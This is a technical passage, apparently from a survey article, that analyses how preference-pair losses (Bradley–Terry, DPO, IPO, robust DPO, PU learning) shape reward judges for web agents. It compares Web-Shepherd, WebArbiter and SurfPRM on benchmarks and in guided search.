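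Kim and colleagues trained two 3B models on identical data, Web-Shepherd with their own objective and the other with the Bradley–Terry loss. The Bradley–Terry model did worse, particularly on tasks from WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data. They conclude that it made poor use of the checklist and responded less to progress on the task. But the models differ in more than the loss. Only Web-Shepherd writes feedback before it judges, and removing that feedback also lowered its accuracy considerably. The WebArena part of the test also has only 69 steps. The comparison is therefore better evidence for having a judge write feedback first than against the Bradley–Terry loss.

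### What the score measures

Suppose that in state $s$ the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $E(a)$, and the sampler that supplies negatives proposes it with probability $M(a)$. The two choose independently. A pair with $a$ as the positive and $b$ as the negative then turns up with probability $E(a)M(b)$, and the same pair the other way round with probability $E(b)M(a)$. Among all pairs that contain these two actions, the share in which $a$ is the positive is

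$$\frac{E(a)M(b)}{E(a)M(b)+E(b)M(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{E(a)}{M(a)} - \log\frac{E(b)}{M(b)}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score

$$r(s,a) = \log\frac{E(a)}{M(a)} + c(s)$$

where $c(s)$ is a constant for each state that the pairs cannot determine. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for pairs of any kind, and also prove that training on the Bradley–Terry loss recovers these preferences.

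The score measures how much more likely the demonstrator is than the sampler to take an action. The derivation doesn't use the quality of the action, so if the sampler behaved exactly like the demonstrator, every action would get the same score, however good or bad it was.

The following example uses invented probabilities for a page with a search box. The first two actions are equally good.

| Next action | Demonstrator, $E$ | Sampler, $M$ | $E/M$ | Score |
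|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the search box directly | 0.59 | 0.20 | 2.95 | 1.08 |
| Click the box first | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Open an irrelevant link | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The model correctly scores the irrelevant link far below the others. But it also prefers filling the box directly to clicking it first, with probability $\sigma(1.08+0.41) = 0.82$, when the correct probability is 0.5. The demonstrator favors filling directly only fairly mildly, at 59 to 40. Most of the gap arises because the sampler clicks first more often than it fills directly.

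The score would equal an action's quality only if the demonstrator favoured each action, relative to the sampler's rate, by exactly as much as its quality warrants. Equally good actions would then need the same ratio $E/M$, so the sampler would have to split its valid proposals 59 to 40, as the demonstrator does. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) reach a similar condition for DPO in *Differential Information*. They show that if the positives come from the reference policy and the goal is a better policy $\pi^*$, the negatives should come from a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$. If $\pi^*$ only removes mistakes and keeps the relative frequencies of good actions unchanged, the ideal sampler chooses good actions in the same proportions as the demonstrator and differs only in making more mistakes.

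Real samplers fall short of this because language models that propose actions on a page have their own habits. The ratio is still a fair guide to quality when the sampler is weak, because most of the difference between it and the demonstrator consists of errors. As samplers improve, habits account for a larger share of the difference.

### Other ways of choosing and judging actions

The scores change when a program picks negatives from the page. If the program is as likely to propose $b$ as the alternative to $a$ as it is to propose $a$ as the alternative to $b$, its part of the score cancels, leaving $\log E(a)$. If people choose two equally good links 59% and 40% of the time, the more popular one would then get a preference of 0.60 over the other. WEPO's choice of neighbouring elements is roughly symmetrical, so a reward model trained on its pairs would mostly learn which elements the annotators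 tend to use, which is also what Mind2Web rewards.

An older result supports the same conclusion. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) trains a model to rank a true example above random ones drawn from a known distribution. The loss subtracts the logarithm of each example's probability under that distribution from its score, so the score itself recovers the probabilities of the true data, even with one random example per true one. For web pairs, if the sampler's probabilities were recorded, we could make a similar correction by adding $\log M(a)$ to the learned score, which would remove the sampler's habits and keep the demonstrator's.

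Judging actions one at a time isn't a way out if the training targets simply call recorded actions good and sampled ones bad. With $k$ negatives per positive, a well-trained model would give an action the probability

$$\frac{E(a)}{E(a)+k\,M(a)}$$

of being good. With three negatives per positive, that is 0.50 for filling the box, 0.18 for clicking it first and 0.02 for the irrelevant link. A checklist can soften this effect to the extent that its judgments depend on the subgoals and not on who proposed the action.

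A written verdict can make the effect stronger. Suppose the label favours filling the box directly in 82% of the relevant pairs. A judge trained to predict the label should choose that action with probability 0.82. Under a reward of +1 or −1, a judge that chooses it with probability $q$ earns on average

$$(2\times 0.82-1)(2q-1)$$

The average reward is highest at $q=1$, where the model always chooses the direct action. It then earns about 0.63, compared with 0.40 if it chooses that action 82% of the time. Apart from the penalty for departing from the first-stage model, reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model from usually choosing the direct action to always choosing it, and the justification may give a plausible reason for the choice.

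### The assumptions, and what filtering changes

The derivation assumes unlimited pairs and a model flexible enough to represent any score. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the model cannot fit the preferences, training finds the closest fit, with more weight on the actions compared most often in the data, so the sampler influences the result a second time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of the samples.

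Both people and the sampler must also have some chance of taking every action. A person never clicks an element that doesn't exist, so $E$ is zero for `click('512')` and its score falls without limit. This is harmless for a judge, since the action is useless. If people take an action that the sampler never proposes, its score rises without limit, whether or not the action is good. If neither ever takes an action, the pairs don't determine its score, and the model has to extrapolate from similar actions elsewhere.

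The demonstrator and the sampler must also choose independently. Kim and colleagues break this assumption by asking GPT-4o-mini for an action that differs from the recorded one. If the sampler picks from its usual distribution with the recorded action removed, the preference for filling the box directly falls from 0.82 to 0.69, even though the usual distributions of the demonstrator and the sampler haven't changed.

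The last assumption is that nobody filters the pairs. Filtering doesn't affect the scores if it treats both orders of a pair alike, as when it drops proposals identical to the recorded action. But some of Kim and colleagues' rules depend on which action was recorded. They drop a pair if the person dragged a slider and the model proposed scrolling, and keep it if the person scrolled and the model proposed dragging. This lowers the score of dragging relative to scrolling.

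A filter can remove every pair that compares two equally good actions without changing the model's preference between them. In the example, Kim and colleagues' rule for preparatory clicks removes the pair in both orders, so the data compare each of the two actions only with the irrelevant link. Filling the box directly is preferred to the link with odds of 59 to 1, and clicking the box first is preferred to it with odds of about 13 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model gives each action a single score that must fit both results, so it still prefers filling the box directly to clicking it first with probability 0.82.

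Keeping the tied pairs with a label of one half works much better than discarding them, at least for models that use scores. If the ties occur as often as before, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put the preference at about 0.51. A judge that reads both actions, such as WebArbiter, doesn't have to rank them by how each compares with the link. If the ties are filtered out, the judge has no direct evidence about the pair and may well treat it as even, or apply a preference learned from other pages.

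### What DPO does with the ratio

If we insert the score into the formula for the best policy, DPO leads to

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{E(a)}{M(a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio now has an exponent. A small $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which magnifies every difference between the demonstrator and the sampler. The next table uses the sampler as the reference policy.

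| Policy | Fill directly | Click first | Irrelevant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (the sampler) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.0002 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | nearly 1 | about 0.000001 | nearly 0 |

A reward that measured quality would lower the probability of clicking the irrelevant link and keep the other two actions at the sampler's ratio of one to three. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ instead nearly eliminates one of those two actions, although both are equally good ways to start a search. The agent can still complete this task with the other action, but the loss matters on a page where that action fails, for example because the site ignores text until someone has clicked the field.

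Many developers first train the policy to imitate the positives and then use the result as the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends this when the model that produced the pairs isn't available. In the example, the reference then starts at the demonstrator's probabilities, and DPO with $\beta = 1$ applies the ratio to them. The probability of clicking first ends up at 0.13 instead of 0.40, as in the row for $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who imitates first therefore needs a larger $\beta$ for the same caution.

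These are the endpoints of perfect training. Real training stops earlier, and the model's behaviour on one page is tied to its behaviour on others. It still moves the model in the same direction, and the change can be hard to notice. DPO's loss depends on the positive's probability only relative to the negative's, so both can fall at once. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), training can mostly lower the probability of the rejected answer, and that probability may then move to answers that are neither chosen nor rejected in the data. On a web page with dozens of elements, many possible actions are in neither group.

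### Imitation by another name

When $\beta = 1$ and the sampler is the reference, the $M$ in the ratio cancels and the policy equals $E$, so training on the preference pairs amounts to imitating the demonstrator.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method based on this idea. SPIN takes a model already trained on human-written answers, has it answer the same prompts, and trains it to prefer the human answers to its own. The improved model then writes the rejected answers for the next round. Nobody checks whether the human answer is better. The process reaches its goal when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, after which the model has nothing more to learn from the pairs.

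SPIN raised a 7B chat model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from data the model had already been trained on. Further ordinary imitation training on that data raised the score by less than one point. The first round of SPIN alone did about as well as DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. So pairs can improve a model even when the only information their labels carry about quality is who wrote each answer. Part of the gain from web pairs could arise in the same way, which would explain how models benefit from data with many false negatives.

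The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. If each round reached its optimum, it would multiply the logarithmic distance between the model and the demonstrator by $1-1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the model would match the demonstrator after one round. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would overshoot by the same distance each time, and in the example its probability of clicking first would alternate forever between 0.13 and 0.60. With $\beta$ below 0.5, each round would move the model further from the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues likewise advise a stronger penalty as the model approaches the human data.

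Other methods aim for the same target more directly. Direct density ratio optimization estimates the ratio between the distributions of preferred and rejected answers without using the Bradley–Terry formula. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, prove that with enough data it converges to the distribution of the preferred answers, which for web pairs is the demonstrator's distribution. The estimate can become unstable when one side gives answers that the other never gives, so *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the ratio with a bounded one. Either method would avoid the extreme results of a small $\beta$ and keep the probability of clicking first at 0.40, but would also copy the demonstrator's detours.

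### One label per page

The 0.82 figure is an average over many pairs from the same state. In the web data, each combination of task, page and history normally occurs once, with one recorded action. If that action was a direct fill and a sampler proposed the click, the data contain no pair from that state in which the click was preferred.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse what DPO does in this situation. If one action is always preferred to another, fitting that preference requires an infinite gap between their scores. The policy then gives the rejected action zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference no longer keeps the policy close to it. With only a few labels, an action that is truly preferred 80% of the time can easily appear to be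 preferred every time. They suggest that a separate reward model is less affected, because in practice developers regularise it, which keeps its scores finite.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a fixed target. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has shifted the policy towards the positive:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

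The loss for a pair is then

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Once $h$ reaches the target, pushing the rejected action down any further increases the loss. In the search example with $\tau = 0.1$ and the sampler as the reference, clicking first would keep a probability of about 0.14, where DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ leaves one in a million. The irrelevant link would keep about 0.0025. IPO therefore limits the damage from a false negative, but it pushes against a tie and a plain mistake with the same target.

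### Losses for flipped labels

Another group of losses assumes that some labels are wrong. In the usual model, someone flips each correct label with a probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, regardless of what the pair contains. Label smoothing hedges against this by training on both orders of the pair, with most of the weight on the recorded one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(a^+,a^-) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(a^-,a^+)$$

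Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this distorts the loss, because its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(a^+,a^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(a^-,a^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss without flips. Under some assumptions about the model and the data, the error of the resulting policy provably grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That factor is 1.25 at a 10% flip rate and 2.5 at 30%.

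A calculation for the tied pair shows that the two corrections have opposite effects. The first column gives the results if the direct fill is the positive in 82% of the pairs, and the second gives them if it is the positive in every pair. The results for IPO are values of $h$, and the others are the preference for the direct fill.

| Loss | Labels split 82 to 18 | Label always the same |
|---|---|---|
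| DPO | 0.82 | rises towards 1 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.89 | rises towards 1 |
| IPO | $0.32/\tau$ | $0.50/\tau$ |

Robust DPO makes the preference stronger because it treats the 18% of contrary labels as partly the result of flips. Here that moves the model further from the correct value of 0.5, though it would be right if the direct fill were better. Smoothing moves the model toward 0.5 but also weakens correct preferences, such as the preference for the direct fill over the irrelevant link, which falls from 0.98 to 0.89.

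Neither loss suits this kind of error, because random flips cannot produce it. If two actions are equally good, unbiased labels favour each half the time, and flipping labels at random, at any rate, keeps the split even. A split of 82 to 18 between equal actions comes from a systematic bias, and more data of the same kind only strengthens that bias in the model. For the same reason, the share of false negatives in an audit can't be used as the flip rate $\varepsilon$.

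Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which means testing several values on pairs held back from training. With web pairs, the same demonstrators and samplers would produce both sets, so a model that had learned their habits would do well on the held-back pairs too. Detecting this problem would require pairs with independently checked labels, including ties. With such labels, a loss that allows for ties would be a more natural choice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO in this way.

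The researchers who proposed these corrections tested them on data from outside web browsing. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped some preferences about film-review sentiment and helpful and harmless chat. Robust DPO performed better than plain DPO or label smoothing, as we would expect, since random flips are the kind of error it assumes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on small artificial choice problems. Among the methods trained on web pairs, WEPO uses the plain DPO loss, and Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter have no term for wrong labels.

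*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) examines a different weakness, poor examples in the imitation stage before DPO. The researchers added lower-quality answers from the unrefined GPT-2-large model to that stage and left the preference pairs unchanged. The resulting model earned less reward than one trained without these answers at the same distance from its reference policy, and caught up only once both models had moved far from their references. This suggests that detours in a web agent's demonstrations can do harm through the reference policy even if every pair is labeled correctly.

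### Treating rejected actions as unlabelled

Learning from positive and unlabelled data drops the claim that the sampled actions are bad. It treats them as a mixture of good and bad actions and uses the known positives to work out which is which. Let $\rho$ be the share of good actions among the sampler's proposals, and let $\ell_{+}$ and $\ell_{-}$ be the losses for calling an action good or bad when a model judges it by itself. The training loss is

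$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim E}\big[\ell_{+}(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim M}\big[\ell_{-}(a)\big] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim E}\big[\ell_{-}(a)\big]$$

The first term teaches the model that recorded actions are good. The second treats every proposal as bad, and the third subtracts the part of this penalty that came from good proposals. In expectation, the total equals the loss we would get if every proposal were labeled correctly.

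This holds only if the recorded actions are a representative sample of the good actions among the proposals, which they aren't in the search example. There, 80% of the sampler's proposals are good, and three quarters of those are clicks on the box, but the demonstrator clicked first only 40% of the time. A model trained with $\rho = 0.8$ would estimate the probability that an action is good as $\rho E(a)/M(a)$, capped at 1. The estimate would be 1 for filling the box directly, 0.53 for clicking it first, and 0.04 for the irrelevant link.

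The estimate still contains the ratio of the demonstrator's habits to the sampler's, so it rates clicking first as doubtful when that action is certainly fine. But 0.53 is much better than the 0.18 that resulted from calling every sampled action bad, and it is far above the value for the irrelevant link. A developer could use that gap to decide which rejected actions to trust as negatives and which to leave out or send to a human reviewer.

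The method also needs a value for $\rho$, which varies from page to page. It may be close to zero on a page with a single correct button, once the program has dropped proposals identical to the recorded action, and above one half on a page with several filters to set. With a single value for the whole dataset, the method would penalize too few mistakes on the first page and too many valid alternatives on the second. Checking a few hundred proposals by hand would give a rough value for each type of action.

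## How well the trained models judge and guide actions

A judge that has partly learned the demonstrators' habits can still be useful, because people who finish their tasks have mostly good habits. Researchers have tested the trained judges in two ways. They count how often a judge ranks the recorded action first on stored pages, and they count how many tasks an agent completes when the judge chooses its actions in a working browser.

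### Two tests on stored pages

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test Web-Shepherd. The benchmark has 776 steps from 220 tasks, with one recorded action and four rejected ones per step. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web and 69 from WebArena. The table gives the share of steps on which each judge scored the recorded action highest. Every judge received the same reference checklist of subgoals.

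| Judge | Mind2Web steps | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 53.6% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 84.0% | 95.7% |

The larger Web-Shepherd got every step right in 61% of the tasks, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. But the general models had to score each action separately, which seems to suit them poorly. On WebPRMBench, where they compare two actions directly, GPT-4o ranked the recorded action first on 66.7% of a larger set of WebArena steps.

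WebPRMBench, by Zhang and colleagues, has 1,150 steps and covers more kinds of site. The next table gives best-of-N accuracy. SurfPRM is a Qwen3.5-9B model that Peng and colleagues trained on their pairs. They left out the Mind2Web steps because these resemble the training data.

| Judge | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
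| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 71.1% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 68.7% | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| WebArbiter, 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| SurfPRM, 9B | – | 70.7% | 73.3% | 60.9% |

Web-Shepherd's 8B model got 66 of 69 WebArena steps right on its own benchmark, WebRewardBench, but 44% of 201 on WebPRMBench, where it did little better than chance on WorkArena. The reference checklists can't explain much of this gap, because the model still got 65 of the 69 steps right with checklists it wrote itself. The rejected actions probably matter more, because those in WebRewardBench came from nearly the same models as Web-Shepherd's training data, while WebPRMBench includes mistakes by models that Web-Shepherd had not learned from. Setup may also have lowered the WebPRMBench score, since Zhang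 and colleagues were running a competitor's model, and a checklist-based judge may need more careful setup than a prompt that compares two actions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

WebArbiter-7B leads GPT-5 by an average of 9.1 points across the four parts of WebPRMBench. About three quarters of this lead comes from Mind2Web, where the gap is 27 points. On the other three parts, WebArbiter judges only about eight more steps correctly than GPT-5, out of 443 in total. This is impressive for a 7B model, but WebArbiter is not clearly better than GPT-5 on these parts.

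WebArbiter's training pairs come from 50 of the websites in Mind2Web. However, 565 of the 707 Mind2Web test steps belong to the parts reserved for websites, or whole subject areas, outside Mind2Web's training set. On WebRewardBench, Web-Shepherd did about as well on these parts (80.4% and 85.9%) as on the rest (82.4%). WebArbiter therefore probably benefits less from knowing the sites than from training on data made in the same way as the test data, with consumer websites, human demonstrators and reasoning added afterwards.

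Zhang and colleagues trained several variants of their 7B model, and the contrast is sharpest there. The table gives best-of-N accuracy again.

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% |
| Imitating verdicts, 10,000 pairs | 60.8% | 58.7% | 56.7% | 39.6% |
| Imitating verdicts, all 30,000 pairs | 60.9% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% |
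| Reinforcement learning alone | 86.0% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 37.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, with principles in the prompt | 88.0% | 46.3% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Distilled reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| Distilled reasoning with principles, 10,000 pairs | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| Distilled reasoning with principles, then reinforcement learning (WebArbiter) | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |

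Training with reinforcement learning alone more than doubled the model's accuracy on Mind2Web, but left it worse than an untrained model on WebArena and AssistantBench. The model had probably learned the annotators' habits and the style of the added reasoning. Both can mislead a judge on WebArena, where the recorded actions came from agents.

The second and third rows show that this isn't a general failure of the pairs, since plain imitation of the verdicts improved the model on all four parts. But tripling the number of pairs raised the four-part average by less than two points and lowered accuracy on WebArena, so more sampled pairs of this kind may not help much.

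### What the stated principles changed

Before comparing two actions, WebArbiter summarises the page and the agent's progress, and lists weighted criteria for the task. For example, it gave "Correctness & safety" 40% of the weight on the GitLab page where it wrongly ranked hovering above clicking.

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows how such criteria can help. An agent has to find the merge request (a proposed code change) behind a broken link and reply to a comment on it. The page lists several merge requests, but none clearly matches the link. Web-Shepherd ranked opening one of them above searching, because opening one looks like progress on a checklist. WebArbiter ranked searching higher, on the grounds that the agent must first identify the right request.

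Imitating 10,000 such justifications written by o3 brought accuracy to between 55.6% and 63.4% on all four parts, without the lopsidedness that reinforcement learning alone produced. Reinforcement learning then added 26 points on Mind2Web, 7 on WebArena, 10 on AssistantBench and 15 on WorkArena.

Some of the benefit presumably comes from o3, a much stronger model whose interpretation of each page is part of the text that the smaller model learns to imitate. But o3's competence isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues distilled reasoning without principles and then applied reinforcement learning, the model scored highest of all the variants on Mind2Web but lower than the untrained model on WebArena. They suggest that without explicit principles, the judge makes up plausible reasons for a choice it made on superficial grounds. Another possibility is that the principles help mainly by keeping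 the judge focused on the task and page at each step rather than on cues specific to one dataset.

These differences are large enough to take seriously, unlike the smaller ones in the table. The AssistantBench column has only 30 steps, and some of its scores can't come from a single run, since 33.6% of 30 isn't a whole number.

### Better pairs and better base models

Peng and colleagues trained each of six base models separately on WebArbiter's sampled pairs and on SurfPRM's, using about 10,000 pairs each time. The table shows their published scores converted to steps won, out of the 443 steps that don't come from Mind2Web.

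| Base model | Untrained | Sampled pairs | SurfPRM's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 148 | 198 | 217 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 184 | 236 | 248 |
| Qwen3-4B | 186 | 243 | 247 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 249 | 258 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 255 | 239 | 286 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 278 | 270 | 293 |

SurfPRM's pairs produced the better judge in every comparison, though twice by 10 steps or fewer. Training on the sampled pairs improved the four older models by 49 to 57 steps but made both Qwen3.5 models slightly worse. A base model that already judges fairly well may learn little from obvious errors and be harmed by wrong labels.

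Different teacher models may also explain part of the differences in the table. If Peng and colleagues used WebArbiter's original justifications, the models trained on sampled pairs imitated o3, while the others imitated the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even with SurfPRM's pairs, the gain shrinks from 69 steps for the weakest base model to 15 for the strongest. By the same count, GPT-5 wins 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wins 302 and Gemini 3.7 Flash wins 296. The trained 9B model thus nearly matches much larger general models, but its base model was already close behind.

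Peng and colleagues repeated the 9B evaluation three times, and the average best-of-N accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point, which shows that the judge is consistent. The repeats used the same 443 steps and apparently the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of steps or on chance during training.

Scores from different groups are harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues report 15.4% best-of-N accuracy on WebArena for the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, while Peng and colleagues report 35.8% for the same model on the same steps. Peng and colleagues withhold the reasoning attached to the candidate actions, which could partly explain the gap if such reasoning confuses a small model. For the untrained 7B model, the two groups' figures differ by only two points.

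### Choosing actions during a task

In reward-guided search, unlike in tests on stored pages, a judge's mistakes affect which page the agent reaches next. All three groups tested their judges on WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o proposing five actions per step. WebArbiter and SurfPRM compare only two actions at a time, so the software picks one of the five through a knockout tournament of four comparisons.

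The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over five websites. The last column gives the result for one of them, GitLab.

| Judge | Policy GPT-4o-mini | Policy GPT-4o | GitLab only, policy GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5% | 33.0% | 40.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.3% | 40.7% | 46.9% |
| WebArbiter, 7B | 40.5% | 47.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10,000 sampled pairs | 32.9% | 38.2% | 44.1% |
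| SurfPRM, 9B | 36.3% | 46.1% | 41.2% |

The trained judges help agents, but prompting GPT-4o-mini to act as the judge hardly does. In Kim and colleagues' own runs, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 31.5% to 26.7%. They also found that GPT-4o-mini with Web-Shepherd as its judge did better than GPT-4o alone, and that running Web-Shepherd cost about a tenth as much as using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Web-Shepherd's written feedback also helped, though less than its scores. When GPT-4o-mini used the feedback to revise actions whose scores had dropped, its success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9%.

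The exception is GitLab, where SurfPRM reduced GPT-4o's success from 56.3% (18 of 32 tasks) to 41.2% (14 of 34). Peng and colleagues suggest that software-project pages look too different from the consumer sites in SurfPRM's training data. But WebArbiter learned from the same demonstrations and didn't lower success on GitLab, so unfamiliar pages can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o was also unusually good at GitLab without help, so SurfPRM had more good decisions to overrule. GPT-4o-mini completed only 34.4% of the GitLab tasks by itself and slightly more, 38.2%, with SurfPRM.

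This table combines results from different tests. The published percentages for Web-Shepherd and the unguided agents are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, and those for WebArbiter with 155. Peng and colleagues' own results are consistent with 171, perhaps because they counted tasks that involve two websites twice. Even if WebArbiter had failed all ten missing tasks, it would have completed 38.2% and 43.6% of the 165, more than Web-Shepherd's 34.5% and 39.4%. Peng and colleagues also copied their unguided results from Zhang and colleagues, who had copied them from Kim and colleagues. The reported gain of 14.21 points for SurfPRM with GPT-4o therefore comes from comparing runs by two laboratories.

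The software around the policy can matter more than the judge. Without a judge, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of WebArena-Lite in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, 31.5% in Kim and colleagues' tests and 47.7% of 155 tasks in *WebOperator*. The last figure is higher than any GPT-4o result in the table. *WebOperator* then gained 4.5 points from a program that rejects invalid actions before the agent executes them. Having GPT-4o propose several actions and score them itself added nothing at first. A trained judge that raises a weak agent's success by 15 points may do much less for a well-built one, especially if some of its benefit comes from catching errors that a simple check would catch.

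GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and have long been superseded, so these results provide little direct evidence about current agents. A better policy leaves a judge less to correct. If each proposal is good with probability 0.8 and one bad step ruins a ten-step task, the agent succeeds about 11% of the time alone, and nearly always with a perfect judge choosing among five independent proposals at each step. At 0.98, the agent already succeeds about 82% of the time alone. A judge can still help, particularly on longer tasks, but it has to find the rare bad proposal without overruling the many good ones. The GitLab results suggest that overruling good proposals is a real risk.

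### Cleaner pairs or better training?

The fairest comparison in Peng and colleagues' search experiment is between SurfPRM's judge and the same base model trained on 10,000 of WebArbiter's pairs. Searches guided by SurfPRM's judge completed four more of the 171 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 14 more with GPT-4o. Even the larger difference, about eight percentage points, is only one and a half times the standard error we would expect from two independent runs of this size, although it agrees with the results on stored pages.

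Neither model in that comparison was trained with reinforcement learning, but the full WebArbiter-7B was. Its reported success rate is higher than SurfPRM's with both policies, at 40.52% against 36.31% with GPT-4o-mini and 47.01% against 46.11% with GPT-4o, though the second gap is too small to be meaningful. WebArbiter-7B also has a slightly higher average best-of-N accuracy than SurfPRM on the three parts of WebPRMBench outside Mind2Web, 69.6% against 68.3%, although SurfPRM's base model is newer and larger. Peng and colleagues leave the full WebArbiter out of both comparisons.

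So a judge trained on noisier pairs with a better procedure does at least as well as one trained on cleaner pairs with a simpler procedure. We can't conclude from this whether the pairs or the procedure matter more, because the two judges also differ in base model, teacher, number of pairs and whether they read the candidates' reasoning. The missing experiment is to run WebArbiter's two training stages on SurfPRM's pairs with the same base model. The pairs already exist, since Peng and colleagues used only 10,000 of their 31,400 negatives, leaving about 21,000 for reinforcement learning, roughly as many as WebArbiter used.

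The two improvements may not simply add up. Cleaner labels might matter more under reinforcement learning, which pushes a judge towards whatever the labels favour. But SurfPRM's pairs have their own regularities, such as a scroll never being the rejected action, and a judge trained with reinforcement learning would probably learn to exploit those too.

### Adding a prediction of the next page

A judge usually has to guess what an action will do. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* gives the judge a written prediction from a world model, a language model trained to describe what the page will be like after an action.

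Training a world model to write out the whole next page works badly, because most of the page doesn't change and the important difference gets lost. Another method uses 7,730 pages from which recorded agents took different actions, with a record of where each action led. The world model describes the result of one action. A second language model sees only this description and two candidate pages, and tries to pick the page that the action produced. The world model is rewarded when the pick is correct. On new examples, its descriptions led to the right page 80.8% of the time, compared with 47.8%, about chance, for a model trained on the same data to write out the accessibility tree.

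The researchers then trained a 7B judge on the WebPRM Collection to give plain verdicts. They kept the labels fixed and changed only the information about each action in the judge's input. They used Zhang and colleagues' published result for the version without predictions.

| Information about the next page | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
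| Predictions from WebWorld-8B, an existing model | 73.2% | 65.6% | 67.4% | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| Predictions from the new model | 89.4% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Average best-of-N accuracy rose by 17 points without new or corrected labels. It came within two points of WebArbiter's, without distilled reasoning or reinforcement learning for the judge. The gain on WebArena doesn't show that the world model works on new sites, because the model learned from WebArena's sites. Accuracy also rose by 13 points on AssistantBench and 9 on WorkArena, which were not in the model's data.

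Predicted results also helped judges that had not been trained on preference pairs. With them, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 42.8% to 54.7% on average. In the search on WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of the tasks when it took its first choice, 21.8% when it ranked five of its own proposals, and 28.5% when it also read the predicted results. Much of the difficulty in judging an action thus seems to be knowing what it does, which models learn only indirectly from preference pairs.

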